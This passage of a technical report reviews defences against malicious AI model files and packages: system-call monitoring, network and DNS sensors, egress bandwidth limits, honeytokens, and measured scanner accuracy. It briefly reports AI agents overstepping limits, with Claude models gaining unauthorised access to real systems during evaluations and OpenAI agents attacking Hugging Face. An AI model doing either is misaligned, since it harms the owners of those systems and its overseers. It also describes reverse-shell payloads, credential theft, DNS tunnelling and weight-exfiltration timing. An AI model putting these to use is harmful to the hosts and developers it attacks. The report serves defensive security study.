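| Writing to login keys or startup files | Strong | None in RE-MOAT's published lists |
| Starting another program | Depends on the program | Keras or TensorFlow runs `uname` |
| Reading the list of user accounts | Weak alone | A system library looks up the current user |
| Reading hardware information | Weak alone | The framework checks the processor or memory |
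| Creating a socket | Weak alone | A library tests the machine's networking |

Starting a shell is a strong signal because a shell lets the payload run almost any program on the machine, and the framework does not need one to load weights or do calculations. Nambiar and colleagues observe that harmless models rarely use the system call that starts a program. ModelShield found 41 malicious models in spring 2026, and 30 of them matched patterns for malicious code execution, a class that includes starting a shell.

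Reading credentials, such as a login key, and then sending data is a strong sign of a malicious component because few innocent reasons for one step would also explain the other. Credentials can also be in less obvious files. Another malicious model that ModelShield detected, disguised as a version of Llama, searched the administrator's command history, which sometimes contains typed passwords. It then collected information about the machine and opened a reverse shell.

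A write to login keys or startup files is suspicious even if nothing follows it. On many Linux machines, the `authorized_keys` file lists the keys that allow remote login to an account. If a payload adds the attacker's key, the attacker can log in after the model stops running. Changes to scheduled tasks, system services or a shell's startup file can also have lasting effects. RE-MOAT's outline for PyTorch loading permits writes only in temporary locations, and its outlines for Keras and TensorFlow permit no file writes at all.

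Creating a socket ranks low because it only prepares a program to communicate. No information leaves the machine until the program connects or sends something. The destination and contents of a connection are much more informative.

Reading hardware information is weak evidence of a malicious component because frameworks use this information to decide how to run calculations. TensorFlow's list permits reading the processor's description, its clock frequency and which processors are switched on. An attacker may want the same details to identify a machine, so the read is stronger evidence if the model later sends data of a similar size.

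Even then, the monitor may misreport what happened. Zhu and colleagues built a test model that contacts a server to reveal the victim's IP address. ModelShield detected it, but one of the alerts was for stealing hardware information. The process had read the processor's description before connecting, but TensorFlow often reads that description for its own purposes. The alert was justified, but its explanation was probably wrong. This looks like the same kind of accidental match as in the hosts-file example.

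### The reverse shell of March 2026

The trace of the fake Qwen2 model contains both strong and weak signals. A user uploaded the model to Hugging Face on March 27, 2026, and the platform's scanners raised no alert in the three days before ModelShield flagged it.

Anyone who compared the file's tiny size with that of a genuine Qwen2 model could have seen, without any monitoring, that the weights were missing. But many users would not check, and Ali and Case point out in *The Model Is the Malware* that automated systems may select and deploy models without human review. A small file can also be harmless, because some repositories hold only an add-on for another model, so only an inspection or a trial run could show whether this one was.

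In the trial run, the system calls came from four processes:

1. The Python process opened the model file and unpacked part of it into a temporary folder. It read the list of user accounts as part of an ordinary user lookup, then reached the payload's instruction and created a new process.
2. The new process loaded standard system libraries, as most Linux programs do when they start, and created another.
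3. The third process started a shell. This matched ModelShield's patterns for malicious code execution. The shell asked for basic information about the system and created a fourth process.
4. The fourth process created a socket and tried to connect to an outside address. This matched a pattern for remote control. It then wrote two short error messages, so the connection probably failed.

Opening and unpacking the file were normal parts of loading. The user lookup would have been a poor reason to raise an alarm, even though it involved a file that attackers often read. RE-MOAT's outline for PyTorch doesn't list that file, so a harmless model packaged the same way might trigger a false alarm unless an analyst accounted for the lookup in advance.

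The evidence became much stronger when the process loading the model created another process. PyTorch's list doesn't include process creation, so an allowlist would have raised an alert before the shell started. ModelShield first found a match when the shell started, and the connection attempt then suggested what the shell was for.

In the full sequence that Ali and Case give for a reverse shell, a process connects to the attacker, redirects its input and output to the connection and then starts a shell. The events here did not follow that sequence, because a shell was already running when its child process tried to connect. ModelShield appears to have caught the model through shorter patterns, one for the shell and one for the outbound connection. It might have missed the attack if it had relied only on the full sequence.

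ModelShield may also have mislabelled the phase of some events in this trace. Ali and Case describe a payload that ran while the model was loading, and the first process is labelled as loading. However, the later processes are labelled as inference, and Ali and Case count the model among the 19 that acted during inference. More than the 22 models they report may therefore have acted during loading. Wrong labels could also affect detection, because ModelShield checks each phase against separate patterns and could check a mislabelled event against the wrong ones.

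Hugging Face removed the model within two days of Ali and Case reporting it. Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the address the shell had tried to reach, also took action against it.

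## What can network traffic reveal?

A defender can watch a machine's network traffic without installing anything on it. The sensor sits at a firewall, router or other point that the traffic has to pass, so a payload that takes over the machine can't easily switch the sensor off. Such a sensor could have recorded the fake Qwen2 model's attempt to connect to an outside address, but not the chain of processes that led to the attempt.

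### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. TLS hides what two machines send each other, but a sensor can still read the destination's IP address, which routers need to deliver each packet, and its port (a number that usually indicates the type of service). The sensor can also record when each packet passes and how much data travels in each direction. It can often read the destination's name as well, because machines commonly look up names in plain text and the first message of a TLS connection usually contains the server's name. Newer protocols can encrypt both, leaving only the IP address to identify the destination.

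| Information | Sensor on the network | Monitor on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Destination address and port | Yes | Yes |
| Timing and volume | Yes | Yes |
| Name looked up | Usually | Only if it decodes lookups |
| Content of encrypted traffic | No | Not from the system call's address and byte count |
| Process that sent the data | Usually not | Yes |
| Files the process read earlier | No | Yes |

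Packets carry the address of a machine or container but no process ID. If a model, its framework and a logging tool all run in one container, their traffic appears to come from a single source.

Some organisations decrypt traffic at a proxy, an intermediate server that inspects it and encrypts it again. This reveals the content, but the organisation must set up every machine to trust the proxy's certificate, and whoever runs the proxy can read users' private data.

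### A theft over ordinary HTTPS

The malicious file disguised as a fine-tuning add-on came from a repository called `test-lora-weights`. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, and the repository's two files had names typical of such weights. According to Ali and Case, the payload sent what it had collected to two IPv4 and two IPv6 addresses during loading. All connections used port 443, the standard port for HTTPS.

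On the network, this would have looked like encrypted web traffic to four servers. A library that downloads a missing part of a model uses the same port and protocol. A large download differs from a theft because most of its data travels inwards. However, the payload had collected only text about the machine and its users, probably a few kilobytes, and many harmless web requests send that much.

The host record was much more informative because it linked the transfer to the shell and the file reads that came before it. ModelShield matched the behaviour to its patterns for information theft, malicious code execution and remote control. A firewall that permitted only port 443 would have let the data through but stopped the fake Qwen2 model, which tried to use port 11014.

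Many malicious models leave even less evidence in network traffic. Of the 41 that Ali and Case found in spring 2026, 14 matched patterns for remote control, the class that includes suspicious outbound connections. The other 27 matched only patterns for actions on the machine itself, such as starting a program. A defender who monitored only the network would probably have missed most of those 27.

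### Connections that stand out

A connection is most suspicious when it comes from a component that should make none, such as one loading a model from the local disk. An inference server must accept connections from users and reply to them, but it may never need to open one itself. A sensor can distinguish incoming from outgoing connections because the machine that opens a connection sends the first packet. The defender can therefore permit incoming requests and investigate every outgoing connection, including any reverse shell.

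This rule works only if the component has no need to connect. Libraries may fetch missing configuration files or send telemetry (automatic reports about usage and errors), so the defender has to turn these functions off or list their destinations.

If the component does need the network, the defender can record its destinations over several weeks and then investigate any new one. Large services change their IP addresses often, so a new address may belong to a familiar service. An attacker can also use a familiar provider. For example, a rule that trusted all of Amazon's addresses would have allowed the fake Qwen2 model's connection. If the component was already contacting an attacker's server while the defender was recording, that server will look like a normal destination.

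Regular contact with one server can indicate that malware is checking in for instructions, which security analysts call beaconing. One way to measure regularity is to divide the standard deviation of the gaps between contacts by their average:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The standard deviation of the gaps between network calls, divided by their mean, measures how irregular the timing is. Gaps of 300, 302, 299 and 301 seconds give about 0.004, which suggests an automatic timer. Gaps of 5, 600, 40 and 1,800 seconds, which might come from a person browsing the web, give about 1.2.

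However, harmless server software often uses timers too, to check that a service is running, set the clock or report performance, so regular contact means little unless the destination is also unfamiliar. The sensor must also record several contacts, which makes this signal more useful in production than in a trial run. A ModelShield trial usually lasts only seconds, too short to reveal a program that checks in every five minutes.

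### Name lookups

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as `example.com` into an IP address. A machine sends its query to a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it passes the query on until the query reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive stolen data as part of the name being looked up, even if the victim's machine contacts nothing except its usual resolver. Researchers call this DNS tunnelling.

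*From Graphs to Gates* (2025), which introduces a detector for DNS tunnels, gives several reasons why they remain hard to find. Firewalls generally permit DNS traffic, and organisations seldom inspect it. The tunnels often carry little data at a time and resemble ordinary lookups. They also often change domain names, so fixed lists of bad domains go out of date.

An early detection method by Nadler and colleagues, *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017), scores each domain on the lookups it receives within a period of time. Its features include:

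- **Length.** Names that carry data tend to be long, because a longer name can hold more of it.
- **Volume.** Machines normally store answers for reuse, so lookups are sparse. A steady stream of data produces many more.
- **Unique names.** Each new piece of data needs a new name, while ordinary programs ask for the same names repeatedly.
- **Meaningful words.** The method compares the longest recognisable word with the length of the part before the domain. Encoded data rarely contains long words.
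- **Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the characters are.

In its simplest form, entropy depends on how often each character occurs. If character $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the name, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The word "google" scores about 1.9 bits per character because it repeats two of its letters. A 32-character string that uses each of 16 characters twice scores 4 bits. High entropy is only a hint, since cloud services also give machines long, random-looking names. Even random names score low if they are short, because a string of $n$ characters can't score above $\log_2 n$ bits.

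Checking both name length and lookup volume works well because a sender who uses shorter names needs more lookups. If each name carries 100 bytes, stealing a 1 MB file would take 10,000 lookups, which should stand out, but a 50-byte access key would fit in one. The detector could then examine only that name's length and characters, because a single lookup shows no pattern over time.

*Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) tests a detector that classifies individual DNS lookups by attributes such as length, entropy and the number of digits and capital letters, with separate models for a research institute and a university campus. The models flagged 95.07% and 98.49% of lookups that the researchers had generated with an exfiltration tool. In one comparison, a detected name and a missed one matched on six attributes, but the detected name had higher entropy and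 more capitals. In another, entropy was similar and length made the difference.

These percentages are per lookup, not per theft. A long transfer takes many lookups, so the detector is less likely to miss the whole transfer than to miss any single lookup. It has only one chance to catch a secret that fits in one lookup.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the source of the test traffic. *Domainator* (2025), by Petrov and colleagues, observes that earlier research barely tested detectors on traffic from real malware. Its related-work survey cites 98% precision for one earlier classifier, but that precision may not hold on traffic from an attacker's own software. *Domainator* itself tries to identify malware from sequences of metadata in the traffic it produces.

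*Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) compares Domainator with a newer method that uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar pieces of data similar short codes so that a program can match them quickly. The newer method's false-positive rate was 96% lower than Domainator's, but the number of false alarms that remain depends on Domainator's original rate and the amount of traffic. The paper suggests that Domainator's character-based features don't generalise well to unfamiliar tunnels. One of the paper's comparisons leaves out two malware families, RogueRobin-PS and Saitama, because they produced too little traffic for a meaningful result, a problem that also arises when the stolen secret is small.

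Monitoring a single AI component is easier than monitoring a whole university, because the component may need to look up only a few domain names. The defender can list those names and investigate any other lookup, regardless of its length or entropy.

### How long it takes to steal weights or a key

Weights are unusually large for something so valuable. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If the defender limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, then

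$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{6}\text{ bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 11.6\text{ days}$$

An access key of some 50 bytes is 20 billion times smaller.

| What an attacker takes | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | 50 bytes | 0.00005 seconds |
| Weights, 7 billion parameters | 7 GB | 1.9 hours |
| Weights, 70 billion parameters | 70 GB | 19.4 hours |
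| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 1 TB | 11.6 days |

A limit is useful only if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time. An attacker who can send $r$ bytes per second for $d$ seconds gets at most $r \times d$ bytes. If the defender needs two days to respond, a limit of 1 MB per second lets an attacker send out about 173 GB. That is 17% of the trillion-parameter model but more than twice the size of the 70-billion-parameter one. Smaller models therefore need a lower limit or a faster response.

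The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. This is easy for a server that returns only text, because 1 MB per second can carry about 250,000 tokens at roughly four bytes per token. Servers that return video and training clusters that copy checkpoints to another site need much more capacity.

AI developers have started to use such limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold the model's weights. Anthropic calls these controls experimental and says that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed. To introduce the controls, the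 company also had to find out what data was already leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

Anthropic was still using bandwidth limits in February 2026, when it said in a risk report that they made theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. At 1 MB per second, transferring 3 TB would take about 35 days. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, bandwidth limits were again among ten listed security controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

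An air gap goes further by leaving a network with no outside connection. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually need one for model weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October the company had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would also need.

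None of these volume limits protects an access key. A backdoor could send one out in a fraction of a second, using too little data to show up on any traffic graph. A defender has to restrict where data can go instead, or detect when someone uses the key.

### Blocking connections by default

An organisation can use default-deny egress, which blocks all outbound connections except those a component needs. The firewall blocks and logs any attempt to reach a destination that isn't on the allowlist. If the allowlist is complete, every logged attempt is worth investigating, whereas on an open network an analyst has to pick out a malicious connection from all the harmless ones.

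The log is most useful if each component has its own container and its own network rules, because the source address then identifies the component. OpenAI says its research infrastructure blocks outside connections by default and allows only those on an explicit list. It uses private links to other services where it can, so it needs fewer routes through the internet and the list stays short. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also air-gapped parts of its infrastructure.

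The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* analyses 70 breaches and estimates that default-deny egress, hardware-backed login and controls on which programs may run could together have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on one person's judgement of what would have happened, and it doesn't show how much egress rules achieve on their own.

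A block can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. A simple precaution is to try a forbidden connection regularly and check that it fails. Anthropic's February report describes automatic tests of this kind between machines that shouldn't be able to communicate.

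A component with no direct route to the internet may still be able to use a shared service that has one, so the defender has to restrict and monitor that service too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It has since been strengthening the separation between risky workloads and the internet. One aim, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), is that an attacker who compromises a single workload or supporting service doesn't automatically gain wider network access.

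### A resolver with an allowlist

Default-deny egress often leaves DNS open, because components still need to look up the names of permitted services. The defender can close this gap with a resolver that answers only for names on an allowlist. The resolver refuses queries for any other name without forwarding them, so data hidden in such a name never reaches the attacker's server. It also logs the time, name and source machine of each refused query.

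Blocking lookups at the resolver is simpler than calculating entropy and works just as well on a single short lookup. The resolver refuses the same name whether a code payload asked for it or an agent did so because of a weight backdoor. For the block to hold, the firewall must also prevent the component from reaching any other resolver, including those that accept encrypted lookups over port 443.

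The resolver can't replace the firewall. The payload in the fake Qwen2 model contained a numeric IP address, so connecting required no DNS lookup and would have left no trace in a DNS log, and only a firewall rule on connections could have stopped it.

The entries on the allowlist should also be narrow. An entry that covers every name under a large cloud provider's domain may include names that an attacker controls. Even an exact list can't prevent a component from sending data to the wrong account on an approved site.

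### Planted secrets

A defender can also plant a false secret, often called a honeytoken, and wait for someone to use it. This takes three steps:

1. The defender creates an access key that gives no access to anything valuable.
2. The defender puts it where a thief would look, such as a credential file or an environment variable.
3. The service that issued the key raises an alarm whenever anyone tries to log in with it.

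No legitimate program needs the planted key, so an attempt to use it is strong evidence of theft. The alarm doesn't depend on the size, timing or encryption of the traffic that carried the key away, so planted secrets are particularly useful for detecting small thefts. If every machine has a different key, the alarm also shows which machine the key was stolen from. Anthropic's 2025 report lists honeypots, decoy systems based on the same principle, among its monitoring measures.

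The payload in `test-lora-weights` collected environment variables, so it would have taken a planted fake key along with any real ones. The fake key would not have made the network traffic look different, but the attacker's first attempt to use it would have exposed the theft.

That alarm comes late, or never if the attacker doesn't try the key. A host monitor can give an earlier alarm by also watching for any process that opens a planted credential file. This alarm is less certain because harmless programs, such as backup tools, may open the file too. Once either alarm is confirmed, the defender should replace the real keys stored on the same machine, because the attacker has probably copied them too.

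## How well does it detect malicious model files and packages?

In most published tests of these monitors, researchers check whether the monitor classifies files or packages correctly, but the correct answer is often hard to establish. Researchers know which files are malicious when they build the attacks themselves, but those attacks may not resemble real ones. Scanning a public hub shows what people actually upload, but nobody has a complete list of the malicious files there, so researchers can't count how many the monitor missed.

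### An early scan with many false alarms

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, built the tracer that later papers call ModelTracer. They found 22,834 model files in the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024, 59% of them in formats they considered unsafe. They then traced 12,973 files during loading. ModelTracer flagged 86, and manual inspection showed that 14 were malicious. The other 72 all created a network socket, assigned it to the loopback address and closed it immediately.

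Ali and Case summarise this result as 84% false positives, which is correct as the share of alerts that were wrong. ModelTracer's precision was therefore 16%, but its false-positive rate was only about 0.6%.

Nine of the 14 malicious files carried the same payload, which gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed a boast. Casey and colleagues concluded that some of the uploaders were only experimenting.

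To look for malicious models that ModelTracer had missed, they also inspected a random sample of 383 models by hand and found none. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If ModelTracer had missed 100 malicious files among the nearly 12,900 it passed, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

### Known exploits and known disguises

Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on 31 proofs of concept, which are working attacks that researchers build to demonstrate a flaw:

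- Four were Zhu and colleagues' malicious TensorFlow models.
- Twenty-three used eight publicly disclosed flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch.
- Four used the Keras layer weakness that Digregorio and colleagues had noticed while studying harmless models.

RE-MOAT detected all 31. To simulate attacks on undisclosed flaws, Digregorio and colleagues used vulnerable versions of the frameworks or turned off the protections that now block the attacks. RE-MOAT had no rules about any of the flaws.

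The attacks were less varied than their number suggests because they had only four goals: planting a Python file that replaces popular packages, stealing a file, revealing the victim's IP address, or adding the attacker's login key. If a flaw allowed only part of an attack, Digregorio and colleagues tested that part. The result is good evidence that RE-MOAT can detect a familiar kind of harm delivered in an unfamiliar way, but weaker evidence that it can detect new kinds of harm.

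Ali and Case ran a similar test with 29 published ways of disguising a malicious model from static scanners. They used the same payload for 25 of these, which reads a private login key. ModelShield detected all 25. Among the static scanners, ModelAudit detected 19, Fickling 18, PickleScan 14 and ModelScan 9.

The other four were again Zhu and colleagues' TensorFlow models, and ModelShield detected those too. PickleScan and Fickling don't support the format. ModelScan and ModelAudit raised alerts, but they raised the same alerts on harmless models with the same operations, so Ali and Case didn't count them as detections.

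Ali and Case chose the login-key payload because it would leave a clear trace. ModelShield's perfect score therefore shows that the disguises made no difference once the payload ran, but not how many other payloads ModelShield would recognise.

### What scans of public hubs found

Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on real uploads, using PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories last changed in 2025. RE-MOAT analysed 77,974 files and flagged 23. The team inspected all 23 by hand and confirmed that they were malicious, with payloads ranging from operating-system commands to reverse shells.

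RE-MOAT raised no false alarms on almost 78,000 files, which is the best evidence so far that short allowlists can describe how ordinary models load. The scan is much weaker evidence about recall, because Digregorio and colleagues didn't report checking the files that RE-MOAT passed. They also monitored only loading, so they would have missed a payload that ran only during inference.

Ali and Case monitored both phases. They scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 10,000 from the data-science site Kaggle. All 41 malicious models that ModelShield found were on Hugging Face. Ali and Case report only confirmed detections, not how many alerts they rejected, so readers can't calculate the scan's false-positive rate.

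The paper describes two of the 41 models as real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 model and `test-lora-weights`. Most of the others look like researchers' attempts to test scanners. The names of 31 of the 41 repositories contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and one account uploaded nine of them. 35 of the models, including `test-lora-weights`, had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them.

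Finding these files is still a fair test of the monitor, because their payloads ran and affected the host. But the files are weak evidence of what criminals upload or how often. Some uploaders may also have wanted scanners to notice their files, while a criminal would have more reason to hide a payload.

By the time of Ali and Case's scan, Hugging Face's own malware scanning had flagged six of the 41 models and part of a seventh. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still available for download.

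Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19, 2026. It scanned 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones, two of which they describe as real-world malware. One was the fake Llama model that searched the administrator's command history. ModelShield found it three hours after upload. The other posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells during loading. ModelShield found it within an hour, but it already had 126 downloads. Even a fast scanner can therefore be too late to protect the first users, unless the hub holds back new files until the scan has finished.

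| Scan of Hugging Face | Models or files analysed | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, March 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 927 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last changed in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,561 |
| Ali and Case, until August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,135 |

These rates don't show a trend, because the researchers selected their models in different ways and used different tools. Each rate is also a minimum, since it includes only the malicious models the tool found.

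### Would static scanners have found the same models?

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on the 41 models from spring 2026. ModelScan detected 12 (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). ModelScan and PickleScan rely on incomplete lists of dangerous functions, and some of the scanners can't read every file format in the collection.

This comparison favours ModelShield in two ways. First, the test includes only the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found, so ModelShield necessarily scores 100% and any it missed are left out. Second, many uploaders were trying to evade a particular scanner. Eleven of the repository names mention ModelScan, and anyone who publishes a file as a ModelScan bypass has presumably checked that ModelScan doesn't flag it. ModelScan would therefore probably detect more than 29% of ordinary malware.

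A second test avoids the first of these problems. Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 files that at least one scanner flagged. Of these, 8 were malicious and 557 were harmless. ModelShield had found 5 of the 8. It missed two that crashed the framework before their payload could run and one that read a sensitive file but did nothing else harmful.

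ModelShield found 5 of the 8 malicious files, a recall of 63%, but with so few files the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The test also couldn't count any malicious models that both ModelShield and the static scanners missed. The two approaches made different mistakes, since ModelShield missed three malicious files that the static scanners together found, while the static scanners raised 557 false alarms.

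General antivirus software appears to be a poor substitute for either. Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. None of the 64 products flagged any of them.

### The shared test set

Several of these tools have also been tested on the same collection of harmless and malicious pickle-based models, from *PickleBall* (2025), by Kellas and colleagues. Their tool, also called PickleBall, is a restricted loader. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions are needed to load the model, and blocks all others.

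Ali and Case used the original labels. Digregorio and colleagues removed three malicious files that work only on Windows and relabelled one that contained no payload, leaving 254 harmless and 80 malicious files. They then scored every tool again after relabelling another 21 malicious files as harmless. Each cell in the table gives the number of false alarms, then the number of misses.

| Tool | Ali and Case (252 harmless, 84 malicious) | Digregorio and colleagues, labels close to the original (254, 80) | Digregorio and colleagues, revised labels (275, 59) |
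|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 0 / 37 | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | – | 0 / 21 | 0 / 0 |
| ModelTracer | – | 1 / 38 | 1 / 17 |
| DynaHug | 252 / 0 | – | – |
| PickleBall | 51 / 0 | 52 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | – | 96 / 0 | 117 / 0 |
| ModelScan | 16 / 9 | 16 / 7 | 35 / 5 |
| PickleScan | 16 / 5 | – | – |
| ModelAudit | 91 / 2 | – | – |
| Fickling | 252 / 82 | 96 / 0 | 117 / 0 |

RE-MOAT and ModelShield raised no false alarms, but with the original labels they missed far more files than most static tools. ModelShield detected 47 of the 84 malicious models, a recall of 56%. PickleBall blocked all 84 but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless models, about one in five. A user who wants one of those 51 has to find another model or turn PickleBall off.

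A low number of false alarms on this collection can be misleading. ModelTracer raised only one, about as many as expected for 254 files at its 0.6% false-positive rate on Hugging Face. The same rate produced 72 false alarms in the larger scan.

Two studies of Fickling got conflicting results. It missed no malicious files in one and 82 of 84 in the other, where it also flagged every harmless file. Ali and Case say it couldn't parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some instructions. They used a newer version than Digregorio and colleagues, who also describe a Fickling mode that enforces its checks while a file loads. The difference probably comes from how each team ran the tool, so neither result reliably measures how well Fickling works.

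### Is a file that only prints a message malicious?

RE-MOAT's misses fall from 21 to none, although its verdicts stay the same. The 21 disputed files contain code that could have been part of an attack but does no harm to the host. Eighteen only print a message or do something similar. One stops with a syntax error, one prepares code without running it, and one tries to run a missing script.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that these files are harmless because they don't compromise the machine. Under the original labels, the files are malicious because they make the loader run code unrelated to the model. RE-MOAT could have flagged the printing, but its allowlists permit models to print, and the researchers chose not to change them.

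Which labels are better depends on what they are used to decide. A user who wants to know whether a file will damage a machine can reasonably ignore a printed message. A hub has more reason to remove the file, because the uploader has shown that the model can run arbitrary code, and the uploader could replace the message with something worse.

The revised labels also make static scanners look worse. When a scanner correctly reports that one of these files contains executable code, the revised labels count the report as a false alarm. As a result, ModelScan's false alarms rise from 16 to 35 and PickleBall's from 52 to 73. Digregorio and colleagues publish results under both the original and revised labels.

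The same dispute affects ModelShield. Sixteen of the 37 samples it missed only printed something, and others couldn't work on the test machine. By roughly the standards Digregorio and colleagues used, about 11 misses remain. Five of those needed software packages that Ali and Case hadn't installed, and ModelShield detected all five once they had. Digregorio and colleagues installed the necessary packages before their test, which gave RE-MOAT an advantage.

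Four of the last six wrote files with names such as `p0wn3d.txt` to unimportant places. Ali and Case say that none of ModelShield's misses was a classification error, because it flagged every harmful pattern it recorded. This is true only if such writes are harmless. RE-MOAT must have flagged the four files that made these writes, since it missed nothing under the revised labels, which still count file-writing payloads as malicious.

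### DynaHug inside and outside its category

Nambiar and colleagues report much better results for DynaHug than Ali and Case do. They tested it on more than 25,000 models and summarised its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DynaHug's best score was 0.9963 out of 1, with one false alarm and 14 misses among 4,050 text-generation models. It scored up to 44% higher than the other detectors tested, which included PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling, ModelTracer and two language models.

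DynaHug scored only 0.40 on the PickleBall collection, where its text-generation classifier flagged every file. The difference between the models used for training and testing may not fully explain this result. On the 41 models from Hugging Face, DynaHug gave the same confidence score to every file it could load, and also to a harmless PyTorch model. Software differences between the machines used for training and testing might have changed the system-call counts enough to make every model look abnormal. If so, a defender would need to retrain the classifier on each new test machine as well as for each task.

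ModelShield had an F1 score of 0.72 on the same collection, and PickleScan had the highest, at 0.88. F1 doesn't count the harmless files a tool correctly passes, so it can't show how the tools would compare on a hub where almost every file is harmless.

### Packages that act during installation

Malicious software can also arrive in a package, and the main public source of Python packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI). *DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that monitors packages during installation. The paper mentions a malicious package, Zebo, which regularly took screenshots and uploaded them to the attacker's server.

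Mehedi and colleagues collected 7,127 malicious packages and 7,144 harmless ones chosen for their similar names or descriptions. They installed each package on one of 16 Raspberry Pi computers and used eBPF tools to record its activity for 120 seconds. They reduced each record to 36 measurements, such as the folders the package opened, the addresses it contacted and the order of its system calls. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each package as malicious or harmless.

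DySec classified 96% of the test packages correctly. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of the harmless packages and missed 4.9% of the malicious ones. Mehedi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a false-negative rate of 2.4% because they calculate both as shares of all the packages in the test.

DySec was also compared with an earlier method that examines a package's files without installing it. A second test in this comparison used packages that appeared or changed between July and November 2024, after the period covered by the training data. In the table of results, both methods use a random forest.

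| Test and method | Harmless packages flagged | Malicious packages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, DySec | 34 of 1,072 | 52 of 1,069 |
| Main test, static method | 30 of 1,072 | 74 of 1,069 |
| Newer packages, DySec | 13 of 500 | 19 of 500 |
| Newer packages, static method | 23 of 500 | 70 of 500 |

DySec had only a small advantage in the main test. With a different classifier, the static method reached 95.3% accuracy and missed 42 malicious packages, ten fewer than DySec. The second test gives a better reason to monitor installation, because the static method missed 14% of the newer malicious packages, twice its rate in the main test, while DySec missed 3.8%.

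Mehedi and colleagues claim that DySec reduces misses by 78.65%. This figure appears to compare DySec's 19 misses with the static method's 89 when it used a single decision tree. When both methods use a random forest, the reduction is 73%.

DySec may have learned to recognise badly made packages as well as harmful ones. In the full collection, 161 packages lacked the files needed for setup, and all of them were malicious. One of the most informative patterns was an attempt to open a file that didn't exist. Mehedi and colleagues interpret this as an attacker probing the machine, but a broken package could produce the same error. A carefully built malicious package might therefore be harder to detect than these results suggest.

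The results cover PyPI as a whole, with no separate figures for AI libraries. DySec also stops recording soon after installation, so it can't detect malicious code that runs only when a program imports or calls the library.

In the second test, DySec raised alerts on 11 packages that Mehedi and colleagues had labelled harmless. They inspected the packages by hand, judged six to be malicious and reported them to PyPI, whose maintainers removed four. The maintainers defended the other two. One included a network tool that attackers also use, and the other, PySocks, had triggered the alert by relaying network traffic, which is its intended function.

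## Can this monitoring catch a backdoor in the weights?

The malicious files and packages in those tests could harm the host only by running the code they contained. A weight backdoor contains no code, so its effect on the host depends on what other software does with the model's output.

### Why a wrong answer looks normal

A neural network calculates its output in layers. In a simple layer, the framework multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds more weights $b$ and applies a fixed function $f$:

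$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model changes the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The matrices stay the same size, so the processor does the same kind and amount of arithmetic as before. The numbers are already in memory, and Digregorio and colleagues observe that matrix operations in general make no system calls.

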